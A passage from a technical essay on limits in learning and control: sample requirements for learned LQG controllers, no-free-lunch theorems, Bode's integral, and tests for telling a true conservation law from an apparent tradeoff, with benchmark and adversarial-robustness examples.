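Lee and colleagues' first example adapts a plant that John Doyle used in 1978 to show that an LQG controller can be arbitrarily sensitive to modelling errors. The plant has two poles at 2 and an actuator of unknown strength. The parameter $\sigma$ sets both the sensor noise and the control penalty. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the curvature grows like $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, while the Fisher information and the optimal cost approach constants. Making $\sigma$ a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the data requirement by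 a thousand.

A better sensor and a smaller penalty on control effort make the learning problem harder because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive. It leaves a closed-loop pole near $1-\sqrt\sigma$, which is barely stable, so a small error in the assumed actuator strength can destabilize the loop. A designer can protect against this by assuming more noise than there is, but this sacrifices some performance once data are plentiful. If the controller sees the whole state, the curvature grows only like $9/\sqrt\sigma$, so reducing $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 multiplies it by 10 instead of 1,000.

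Bode's total does not reflect any of this, because the plant contributes 2 bits per step whatever the value of $\sigma$. Lee and colleagues also give a version with both poles at −0.5, which contributes nothing, yet its curvature still grows like $2.53\,\sigma^{-3/2}$. They acknowledge that the example is contrived but point to similar sensitivity in real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others.

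The second example has a non-minimum-phase zero at $1+\xi$ and two poles at 1. As $\xi$ shrinks, the zero comes closer to cancelling a pole, and the sensor provides less information about part of the state. If the engineer collects data while running the optimal controller, the Fisher information grows no faster than $\xi^{-3}$, while the curvature grows at least as fast as $\xi^{-7}$. Because the curvature grows faster than the information, halving $\xi$ multiplies the excess cost by about 16. The optimal cost rises by a factor of at most about 8, so the excess at least doubles relative to it.

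In a third example, the curvature rises and the information falls as a design parameter $s$ grows. This parameter determines how strongly the sensor responds to the second state variable. For large $s$, the optimal cost is about 28, the curvature is about $86s$, and the information per step is about $18.6/s^2$. At $s=100$, keeping the excess cost to 1% of the optimum requires at least 4.1 million steps of data. Adding random test inputs with a standard deviation of 100 during the experiment raises the information per step to $17{,}600/s^2$ and lowers the requirement to about 4,400 steps. In both cases, the required number of steps grows as $s^3$.

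An engineer who chooses the sensor can take this into account. In a variant with different noise and $s$ between 0 and 3, increasing $s$ lowers the optimal cost but makes the plant harder to identify. The best value of $s$ therefore rises with the amount of data. This is a design tradeoff in the strict sense, because the engineer can ease it by collecting more data or running better experiments.

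### When more data don't help

The excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$ only if the experiments provide the information needed to design the controller. Suppose the plant is $x_{k+1}=ax_k+bu_k+w_k$, where $w_k$ is noise, and the engineer always applies $u_k=-0.5x_k$ while collecting data. The state then follows $x_{k+1}=(a-0.5b)x_k+w_k$, so the data depend only on $a-0.5b$. A plant with $a=1$ and $b=1$ produces the same statistics as one with $a=1.5$ and $b=2$, so no amount of such data is enough to distinguish them, even though their best controllers differ. Lee and colleagues show that this can happen even when the engineer runs a nearly optimal controller, and that random test inputs solve the problem.

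A wrong model can also leave a permanent excess cost. In a variant of the Doyle-type example, the designer's model has an error of $\varepsilon$ in one entry that the learner never estimates. The excess cost then settles near a multiple of $\varepsilon^2H$, which can be arbitrarily large for small $\sigma$. Neither failure is a limit set by the plant, because a different experiment or a richer model would remove it.

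*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that the data needed just to stabilise an unknown linear plant can grow exponentially with the number of state variables if the plant has fewer inputs than states. Under some extra structural assumptions, the growth is at most exponential.

Learning to stabilise a plant can take exponentially many samples even when the plant is easy to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) constructs examples where noise excites every part of the state, which can make identification easy, but where no single controller of the permitted kind stabilises two nearly identical plants. Until the data distinguish the two plants, any controller the learner picks will fail on at least one of them.

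### Policies outside the theorem

All these results depend on the kind of controller permitted. Lee and colleagues' theorem allows any learning algorithm, including a deep network trained on the data, but the algorithm must return a linear controller that doesn't change over time. The theorem also requires a common bound on how strongly the permitted closed loops amplify signals. It doesn't cover a neural network used as the controller or a controller that keeps learning while it runs.

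The justification for considering only linear policies is that the optimal LQG controller is linear when the plant is known. That argument is weaker for an unknown plant, because an adaptive controller can correct its first estimate of the plant using data it gathers during operation. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, the restriction to linear policies can be dropped with little change in the result if the controller observes the whole state. But the nonlinear policies this allows still choose each action using only the current state and data gathered before operation, so they don't adapt either.

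Khargonekar and colleagues built a periodic controller that stabilises, without any data, a plant whose unknown gain can lie anywhere in a tenfold range. A learner restricted to linear time-invariant controllers must first collect enough data to narrow that range.

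## Using no-free-lunch theorems without overreading them

No-free-lunch theorems weight every possible problem equally, and under that weighting all learners, or all search methods, perform equally well on average. He and colleagues' bound on average risk instead covers a range of plants that the designer chooses. The no-free-lunch theorems are correct, but they don't imply that an agent in a particular environment must get worse at some tasks if it improves at others. Linear loops do have a tradeoff of this kind, since a loop that suppresses some frequencies must amplify others.

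### The conservation law for learners

Schaffer (1994) proved in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that a learner whose accuracy is better than random guessing in some learning situations must be worse than random guessing by the same total amount in others.

Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, spells out the assumptions. A learning situation has a finite set of inputs, a probability of meeting each input, and a list $V$ giving the probability that each input's correct label is 1. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples, where $n$ is smaller than the number of inputs that can occur. Its score counts only inputs that were not among the examples. For any two learners $L_0$ and $L_1$,

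$$\int \bigl[\mathrm{acc}(L_0;V)-\mathrm{acc}(L_1;V)\bigr]\,dV = 0 ,$$

where the integral gives every possible $V$ the same weight.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) illustrates the same result with cross-validation, which tries several learning methods on held-out data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged uniformly over all targets (the possible true rules for labeling inputs), the two procedures are equally accurate on unseen inputs.

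### Eight targets on three inputs

A small example with three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible targets, and the learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. The table compares a "copier", which predicts the label it has seen twice, or 0 if the two labels differ, with a "contrarian", which predicts the opposite of the copier.

| Labels seen | Targets that fit | Copier is right on | Contrarian is right on |
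|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each pair of seen labels fits exactly two targets, which disagree about the third input, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner picks one of two predictions for each of the four possible pairs of labels, so there are 16 deterministic learners, and each is right on four of the eight targets. Random guesses also average 50%, and the results are the same if the learner trains on a different pair of inputs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a formula for any number of labels. With ten labels, every learner's average error on unseen inputs is 90%.

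The restriction to unseen inputs is necessary in this example. If the score covers all three inputs, a learner that remembers its two training labels averages 83%, and one that contradicts them averages 17%. But the restriction matters little when there are many possible inputs, because a test input is then almost never in the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider inputs with 40 binary features, all combinations equally likely, and up to a million training examples. Including the seen inputs changes the expected error by at most about one part in a million.

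The result also depends on the scoring rule. Wolpert (1995) notes that it holds when a prediction is scored as right or wrong, but not for squared error. In the three-input case, a learner that always predicts ½ has a squared error of 0.25 on every target, while one that predicts 0 or 1 averages 0.5 across targets. Predicting ½ is therefore better on average, even with no knowledge of the target.

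### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready proved a similar theorem for search algorithms in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). These algorithms evaluate a cost function at one point after another, using the results so far to choose the next point. Averaged over all cost functions, they all perform equally well. For example, an algorithm that moves uphill is, on average, no better at finding a maximum than one that moves downhill. The theorem requires the sets of points and possible costs to be finite. It measures performance only from the costs found and counts only distinct evaluations, so revisiting a point does not count against an algorithm.

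The proof for three points with values 0 or 1 uses the same eight functions. The first point an algorithm evaluates has the value 0 in four of them and 1 in the other four. Whichever point it evaluates next, the value is 0 in half of the functions still possible, and the same is true of the last point. Each sequence of three values therefore occurs for exactly one function, so any score based on the sequence has the same average over the eight functions for every algorithm.

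Wolpert and Macready extend the result to algorithms that make random choices, and to cost functions that change during the search, if one averages over all the one-to-one ways they might change. They also point out that two algorithms with equal averages aren't interchangeable, because one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many.

### Sets closed under permutation

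The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened version, in which all algorithms have the same average performance over a set if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points produces a function that is also in the set.

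For example, the set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation. An algorithm looking for the 1 needs two evaluations on average, whatever order it checks the points in. Without 001, the set is no longer closed and the order matters. Checking the first two points first takes 1.5 evaluations on average, while checking the third point first takes 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. If functions take only the values 0 and 1, then for each possible number of ones, a closed set must contain either all the functions with that many ones or none of them. On three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. On four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and on five points, 63 of about 4.3 billion are.

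This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it weights every set equally, which is as arbitrary as weighting every target equally. A better argument is that most practical problems have structure that shuffling destroys. If the height of a landscape changes only slightly from one point to the next, a shuffled version usually has cliffs. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* likewise argues that the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed.

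Closure under permutation is the condition for the no-free-lunch theorem for search, but it doesn't guarantee that all learners predict equally well. For example, the set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation, yet any two labels determine the third, so one learner can always predict it correctly while another always gets it wrong.

*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit points also break the search theorem's closure condition. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) uses the 24 orderings of four items as search points and enumerates all $2^{24}$ functions that assign each ordering a 0 or a 1. It finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others on restricted classes of these functions, and presents this as a challenge to the theorem's universality. But the sharpened theorem already allows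 for such differences. If two algorithms that never revisit a point differ in average performance, then either the functions are not equally likely or the class is not closed under every rearrangement of the 24 points.

### Worlds that are not uniform

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accept Schaffer's law but object that it sums performance over all targets without regard to how likely each one is. They conclude that the law is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where labels already seen provide no information about the rest.

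Suppose that in the three-input case the targets 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have 1/12. The copier is then right two thirds of the time, and the contrarian one third. Rao and colleagues show that expected performance is conserved only if the probabilities have certain symmetries. In this example, the two targets in each row of the table would have to be equally likely, although some rows could be more likely than others.

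Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Wolpert's reply that an unequal weighting could favour either learner. If 001 and 110 had the high probabilities instead, the contrarian would be right two thirds of the time. Wolpert therefore argues that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that the actual weighting suits it. Wolpert and Macready argue similarly that structure in a problem justifies a particular search algorithm only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm.

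Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has only moved the assumption up a level, since treating all weightings alike needs as much justification as treating all targets alike. They keep a weaker statement that doesn't need a uniform average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This rules out a universal learner, but doesn't imply that all learners are equally good.

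### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also explain how learning theory can recommend some algorithms over others. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, such as a set of candidate classifiers. The model contains the user's assumptions, and the algorithm's guarantee is relative to that model.

Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose there are $|\mathcal F|$ candidates and $n$ examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The expected error of the chosen candidate then exceeds that of the best one by at most

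$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}} .$$

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that picks the candidate with the *most* training errors ends up within 2.6 points of the worst candidate.

The guarantee holds for every distribution, including those in Wolpert's uniform average. This is consistent with the claim that the two algorithms are equally good under that average, because when there are many possible inputs, the best and the worst of the million candidates both have an expected error close to 50% under it. The algorithm still finds one of the best candidates, but that candidate is hardly better than the others.

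The guarantee doesn't show that the model was a good choice. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning fits their account less neatly. A large network can represent almost any function, so the set of candidates excludes little. The useful assumptions seem to come partly from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions.

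### A shared bias toward simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that this preference for simplicity matches the structure of real data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. Nearly all strings are incompressible. The probability that a program at least $k$ bits shorter than a uniformly random string can print it is at most $2^{1-k}$, or about one in half a million for 20 bits. A uniform average over targets is therefore taken almost entirely over labels without a pattern.

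Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels look like this by using trained networks to compress them. Their code for a dataset's labels contained the compressed network plus the information needed to correct its predictions. For two standard image collections and most of the tabular datasets they tried, this code was much shorter than a direct list of the labels. This rules out, with very high confidence, that the labels were drawn from a uniform distribution.

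They then looked for the same preference for simplicity in the networks. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, and gave them to computer vision networks. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks compressed well enough to prove bounds on their error on new data, and these bounds accounted for most of the measured performance. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate. Language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple sequences, so this bias can't come entirely from training data.

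The label results are strong evidence against a uniform weighting of targets, at least for the kinds of data people choose to collect. They are weaker evidence about any particular task, because two simple rules can agree on all the training data and disagree on the next case.

### Free lunches in self-play

The search theorem requires that performance depend only on the values an algorithm has found. Wolpert and Macready show in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this assumption fails in self-play, where agents train against each other to produce a champion. The champion then faces an opponent who may use replies that never came up in training.

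In their smallest example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible games. A move's score is its worst payoff over the opponent's replies. Suppose the player tries each move once against the second reply, then picks one for the real game. Averaged equally over all 16 games, the move with the higher practice payoff scores 0.69, and the move with the lower one scores 0.56. Choosing without practice scores 0.625.

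A player's average payoff also depends on which practice games they choose. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the opponent again has two replies, a player averages 0.43 after testing both replies to one move, 0.42 after testing a single reply to each of two moves, and 0.33 without practice.

Wolpert and Macready prove that some self-play algorithms score higher on average, though not in every game, even though they describe these algorithms as superior for all problems. For example, suppose payoffs can be ⅓, ⅔ or 1. One move earns ⅔ in practice games and 1 against the untested reply, while another earns 1 in practice games and ⅓ against the untested reply. Picking the move with the better practice result then gives the lower score.

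Biological coevolution usually has no champion to test afterwards, and Wolpert and Macready show that the no-free-lunch result still holds there if joint strategies never repeat. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* states that the general question of which kinds of coevolution have free lunches is still open.

### Comparison with Bode's integral

No-free-lunch theorems and the entropy version of Bode's integral share a step in their proofs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who forecasts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Three days have eight possible histories. Every forecasting rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If $d_k$ is the outcome on day $k$ and $\varphi_k$ is the forecast, the mistakes are

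$$e_k = d_k \oplus \varphi_k(d_1,\dots,d_{k-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 0 if its two inputs agree and 1 if they differ.

This has the form of a feedback loop with one step of delay. Each forecast uses only earlier outcomes, so every list of mistakes comes from exactly one history. The mistakes then have the same entropy as the outcomes, just as the error in a delayed loop that starts from a known state has the same entropy as the disturbance. This holds for every deterministic forecaster in every world, uniform or not.

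Forecasters can differ in accuracy even when their mistakes have the same entropy rate. Suppose the outcomes follow the binary string described earlier, which repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 and has an entropy rate of 0.47 bits per step. A forecaster who expects repetition is wrong 10% of the time and one who expects change is wrong 90% of the time, but the entropy rate of their mistakes is 0.47 bits in both cases. No forecaster can be wrong less than 10% of the time, because the entropy rate of the mistakes would then fall below 0.47 bits. In a uniform world the entropy rate is 1 bit, which the mistakes can match only if they occur exactly half the time. Every forecaster therefore has the same accuracy, which is the no-free-lunch result.

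| | Bode's integral | No-free-lunch theorems |
|---|---|---|
| What the total covers | All frequencies in one loop | All possible targets or cost functions |
| What fixes the total | Delay, closed-loop stability and the unstable poles | Symmetric weights on the possible problems |
| Where the cost falls | On the same loop, at other frequencies | On problems the agent may never face |

An engineer can observe the amplification that Bode's integral requires by applying a disturbance at one of the amplified frequencies. The effect may be small in normal operation, if the disturbances have little power at those frequencies, but the amplification is still a property of that loop. By contrast, if the true target is 000, the copier is always right, and its poor performance on 001 has no effect on anything. The same goes for He and colleagues' risk bound, because the engineer has only one plant.

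An agent that faces many tasks can perform poorly on those that don't fit its assumptions. How much its overall performance suffers depends on the actual mix of tasks, which the theorems don't specify. An opponent who knows a deterministic forecaster's rule can force the worst result by choosing each outcome to contradict the forecast, which produces the one history in eight where every forecast is wrong.

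## Testing whether a tradeoff is a conservation law

Bode's integral and the no-free-lunch theorems both fix a total, but only Bode's integral requires a system's gains to be offset by losses in that same system. Many tradeoffs reported in trained systems are supported only by a plot in which one score falls as another rises, not by a theorem. Six questions help to assess whether such a plot is good evidence of a conservation law. If the answer to an early question is no, the later ones often don't matter.

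### Is the conserved quantity defined for this system?

A conservation law needs a quantity that an engineer can compute for each system and add up. In a linear loop this is $\ln|S|$, the logarithm of a ratio between two signals in the same units, so changing the units doesn't affect the total. The sum of benchmark scores, however, depends on the scale of each score. Suppose one model scores 80 on accuracy and 40 on robustness, and another scores 70 and 50. Both total 120, but marking robustness out of 50 instead of 100 changes the totals to 100 and 95.

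The quantity can also be missing in a feedback loop. If an agent keeps learning, the statistics of its error may never settle, and then it has an entropy rate but no sensitivity-like function. If the disturbance and the error are words or symbols, even the entropy rate is unavailable in this form, because differential entropy is undefined for such signals, as Martins and colleagues note.

Tradeoffs usually fail here because someone has borrowed the picture of the waterbed without saying what the water is.

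### Is its total the same for every policy?

If the total varies between policies, a better policy may simply have a better total. Grauer checked whether the total varied across three versions of one of the X-29's control loops: a basic loop, the same loop with its sensor and filters added, and a third with an extra filter to recover the lost phase. The integral of $\ln|S|$ was 9.5872 each time, which is $\pi$ times the unstable pole. But the available bandwidth, which Stein had treated as a property of the hardware, changed from about 25 to 16 to 40 radians per second.

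A test for a conservation law should include badly tuned policies, since the law would hold for them too. If only the best policies fall on a line, the line is a frontier rather than a conservation law. The usual problem with a nonlinear plant is that the supposedly conserved total depends on which states the policy visits, as in Yüksel's theorem.

### Is the statement an equality or a one-sided bound?

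If a tradeoff is an equality, improving one quantity always worsens another. A one-sided bound may allow a system that hasn't reached it to improve one quantity without worsening another, and sometimes no system can reach the bound.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, extend their lower bound on the size of the error to unstable linear plants by multiplying it by the product of the unstable eigenvalues. For the plant $x_{k+1}=2x_k+e_k$, where the error is $e_k=d_k+u_k$ and the disturbances $d_k$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the bound implies that the largest error is at least 2. The rule $u_k=-2x_k$ gives errors of up to 3, and no controller can do better. To see why, let $M$ be the largest magnitude that the state reaches. When $x_k=M$, the correction $u_k$ must be $-(M+1)$ or lower, or a disturbance of +1 would push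 the state past $M$. A disturbance of −1 then produces an error of at least $M+2$ in magnitude, and $M$ is at least 1 because the disturbance alone spreads the next state over an interval of length 2. The bound of 2 is therefore correct, but no controller can reach it.

Two controllers' risk curves can cross even when one controller has lower total risk, so treating a crossing as proof of an exact exchange is a common mistake. *Fundamental Limits of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) reports a waterbed effect in simulations of controllers built from recorded data. One controller has low risk when a plant parameter is small, while another, designed to minimise average risk, does well near the centre of the range. The second also has the lowest total risk of the four controllers tested, so switching to it from the first lowers total risk as well as redistributing it.

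Fang and Zhu state exactly when a controller attains their bound on the per-step error. The error must contain no information about earlier disturbances or the starting state, and it must be Gaussian to minimize variance or uniform to minimize the peak. The first condition suggests training a model to predict the next error from past errors. If the model can predict part of it, a controller that is free to correct the error one step later can subtract the prediction and reduce the variance.

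### Is the disturbance class fixed and independent of the agent?

A total that is conserved under one class of disturbances may not be conserved under another. If a spam filter catches more fraud this year but also blocks more legitimate mail, the cause might be a tradeoff inside the filter, or it might be that senders changed their messages in response.

If the disturbance adds to the error, an engineer can recover it by subtracting the agent's correction from the error. The engineer can then run two policies in random order and compare the recovered disturbances to see whether both policies faced the same conditions. A clear difference means that the policies influence the source of the disturbance, so their errors aren't directly comparable.

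### Do more data, sensors, computation or a redesigned plant relax it?

If more data or computation relaxes a tradeoff, the tradeoff isn't a conservation law, although a law may still limit how far it can be relaxed. For example, the risk bound of He and colleagues falls as data accumulate. A new sensor may relax Bode's limit by supplying side information, but this doesn't disqualify the limit as a conservation law, because it still holds for every controller without that sensor.

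Redesigning the plant can also change the total without refuting the law. In Stein's formula for the X-29, the peak sensitivity depends on the unstable pole, the available bandwidth and the range of frequencies over which the aircraft has to perform well, but not on the amount of flight data. With Stein's figures, guaranteeing the usual phase margin would have required slowing the instability from 6 radians per second to about 2.5, or raising the available bandwidth from 40 to about 82.

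Varying only one resource makes it easy to mistake a tradeoff for a conservation law. A tradeoff that persists with ten times as much data may still disappear with a better sensor.

### A learning agent is a causal controller

The entropy inequality does well on these questions, and it applies to learning agents without a new theorem. Let $s_k$ be everything the agent has stored at step $k$, including its network weights, its memory and the internal state of its training algorithm. Let $o_k$ be its latest observation and $r_k$ any random numbers it uses. Then

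$$s_k = U(s_{k-1},o_k,r_k), \qquad u_k=\pi(s_k),$$

where $U$ is the update rule, which includes learning, and $\pi$ turns the stored information into an action. Substituting the first equation into itself until only the starting state is left gives

$$u_k=\varphi_k(o_1,\dots,o_k;\;r_1,\dots,r_k;\;s_0).$$

This is a causal controller with memory, generally nonlinear and time-varying. $U$ can include a gradient step, which adjusts the weights to reduce a measured loss. The entropy inequality therefore applies to the agent when disturbances are additive and external, the loop has at least one step of delay, and the agent receives no side information.

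The size of the network does not affect the bound. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, and Fang and Zhu point out that their bound holds for all of those functions. The agent's starting state $s_0$ includes its trained weights, so the condition about side information also rules out weights that have memorised the coming disturbances.

Suppose an agent has to learn the coefficient of the autoregressive disturbance $d_k=0.9\,d_{k-1}+v_k$ while it runs. If it estimates the coefficient by least squares from past disturbances and subtracts its prediction, the error variance after $n$ steps is about $1+1/n$. That is about 1.01 after 100 steps and 1.001 after 1,000, compared with the usual minimum of 1.

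### Does the agent's objective depend on the conserved quantity?

A limit can apply to an agent and hardly affect its task. Consider a pump that delivers a dose every minute, with an independent random error $w_k$ of variance 1 in each dose. The controller keeps a running total of past errors and subtracts it from the next dose. This cancels the previous disturbance one step late, so

$$e_k=w_k-w_{k-1}.$$

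The entropy rate of the error equals that of the disturbance, as the theorem requires, and the variance of each dose rises from 1 to 2. On both measures, the controller has achieved nothing or made things worse. But over 100 doses the errors add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100}e_k=w_{100}-w_0,$$

because every other term cancels. The total has variance 2, compared with 100 without control, so its standard deviation falls from 10 to 1.4. If the patient's health depends on the total amount delivered, this is a large improvement. If a single excessive dose is dangerous, the controller is harmful.

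Causality still imposes a small limit here. No controller with a one-step delay can bring the variance of the total below 1, because $w_{100}$ arrives too late to correct.

Quality engineers know the same rule from statistician W. Edwards Deming's funnel experiment, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target. A University of Alberta page on the experiment describes moving the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last error, and calls such needless adjustment "tampering". MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the conditions under which control increases variance are uncommon in the continuous process industries. The rule's effect depends on the disturbance: it doubles the variance of white noise but cuts the variance of the autoregressive disturbance above from 5.26 to 1.05.

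Audio engineers use the rule on purpose. Rounding a digital signal adds an error to each sample, and a noise-shaping circuit subtracts the previous rounding error from the next sample. The lecture notebook *noise shaping* plots the resulting spectrum, $|1-e^{-i\omega}|^2$. Noise power falls over the lowest third of the frequency range and rises to four times its original level at the top. Gerzon and Craven (1989) showed that such circuits can approximate any desired noise spectrum, and that the lowest possible noise level for a given spectrum is the one that preserves the channel's information capacity. Within this limit, designers can move the noise to frequencies where listeners are least likely to notice it.

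### Reading the movement of a frontier

Often nobody has proved a theorem about a tradeoff, and the only evidence is the results of successive generations of systems. Those results show the frontier, which is the set of best combinations of two measures, such as speed and accuracy, achieved so far. If the frontier stays in place while designers try hard to move it, that suggests a limit. If it moves outward, the earlier tradeoff was at least partly due to design.

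The X-29 is an example of a tradeoff frontier that didn't move. Stein reports that several teams failed to find an acceptable controller and that the aircraft flew only after the authorities relaxed its specification. Decades later, according to Grauer, engineers also lowered the robustness requirements for the X-59, which is about half as unstable as the X-29 but has a structure that starts to vibrate at about half the frequency. The two aircraft use the same actuator, which one could reasonably have blamed for the difficulty if Bode's integral didn't explain it.

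An outward move can also mislead, because performance may have worsened somewhere that nobody measured. For example, suppose two linear loops have sensitivity functions $1-0.5z^{-1}$ and $1-0.9z^{-1}$. From the first loop to the second, $|S|$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at $\omega=0$ and from 0.62 to 0.50 at $\omega=\pi/6$, but rises from 1.5 to 1.9 at $\omega=\pi$. The average of $\ln|S|$ over all frequencies is zero for both loops. An engineer who tested only the first two frequencies would wrongly conclude that no tradeoff exists.

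A tradeoff curve from a single method does not establish a limit on all methods. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies how strongly training penalises complex policies. A stronger penalty reduces the drop in performance when the environment changes, but also lowers final performance in each environment. This result comes from adjusting one setting of one method, so another algorithm might still do better on both. Part of the effect may also come from the measure, which compares performance just after a change with performance just before it. An agent that never learned anything would look robust by this measure because its performance could hardly drop.

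### Selection and changing tests

Selection can make a tradeoff appear where none exists. Suppose models' scores on two abilities are independent, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and developers publish only models whose scores add up to more than 1. Among the published models, the correlation between the scores is −0.5.

Selective reporting can also make it look as if there has been progress. If 20 equally good models each solve any given task with probability 80%, independently of one another, the best of them will score about 83% on average on a test of 500 tasks. A developer who reports only that score appears to have moved the frontier by three points. Selective reporting can hide progress too, because the public frontier doesn't move when a developer keeps its best model private.

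Changes in the test are harder to spot. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI systems to fix, gives a single score, but the same difficulties affect each axis of a frontier. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised against using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which might have looked like a limit. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

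These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. But in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of the benchmark put the top score at 93.9%. A flawed test may still accept some correct solutions, so the ceiling may never have been at 84%, and the plateau wasn't good evidence of a limit. Models may also have seen the solutions during training, a problem OpenAI had raised, so the later rise isn't clear evidence of better programming.

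Scores also depend on the software around a model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the program through which a model works on the tasks, so scores from before and after the upgrade can differ even for the same model. Scores from different benchmarks can't be joined into one series. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has harder tasks, so a chart that joined the two benchmarks would show a sharp drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

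Even a stable test can fail to measure some of what a tradeoff makes worse. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader, and would have rejected many of them. A higher pass rate may therefore come with code that maintainers don't want.

The best protection against a misleading comparison is to run old and new systems on the same fresh tasks, with the same scaffold and amount of compute, and include measures that nobody used to choose the systems. If the tradeoff frontier still doesn't move, the next step is to look for a proof of the limit, because a failed search for better designs can't show that none exists.

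## Applying the tests to trained classifiers and reinforcement-learning policies

Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples usually make more mistakes on ordinary images, and some researchers have suspected that this tradeoff is unavoidable. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount.

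### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number $\eta$, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of enough of them predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time.

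The attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta$, which is enough to make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class but far too little to flip the strong feature. A classifier that averages the weak features then drops below 1% accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

No classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. Without an attack, 5% of positive examples have a strong feature that is wrongly −1 and weak features that look positive. Under attack, 95% of negative examples have this same combination. A classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, and the second is 19 times as common, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

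More data can't relax this bound, because it follows from the distribution itself. But the bound is one-sided and doesn't imply a conserved quantity, since guessing at random gives 50% on both measures and using the strong feature gives 95% on both.

### Whether real images are like that

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real images don't have this problem. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel.

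| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes in training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack size. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is always right under attacks of size less than $r$, because the attacked image is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff results from current training methods.

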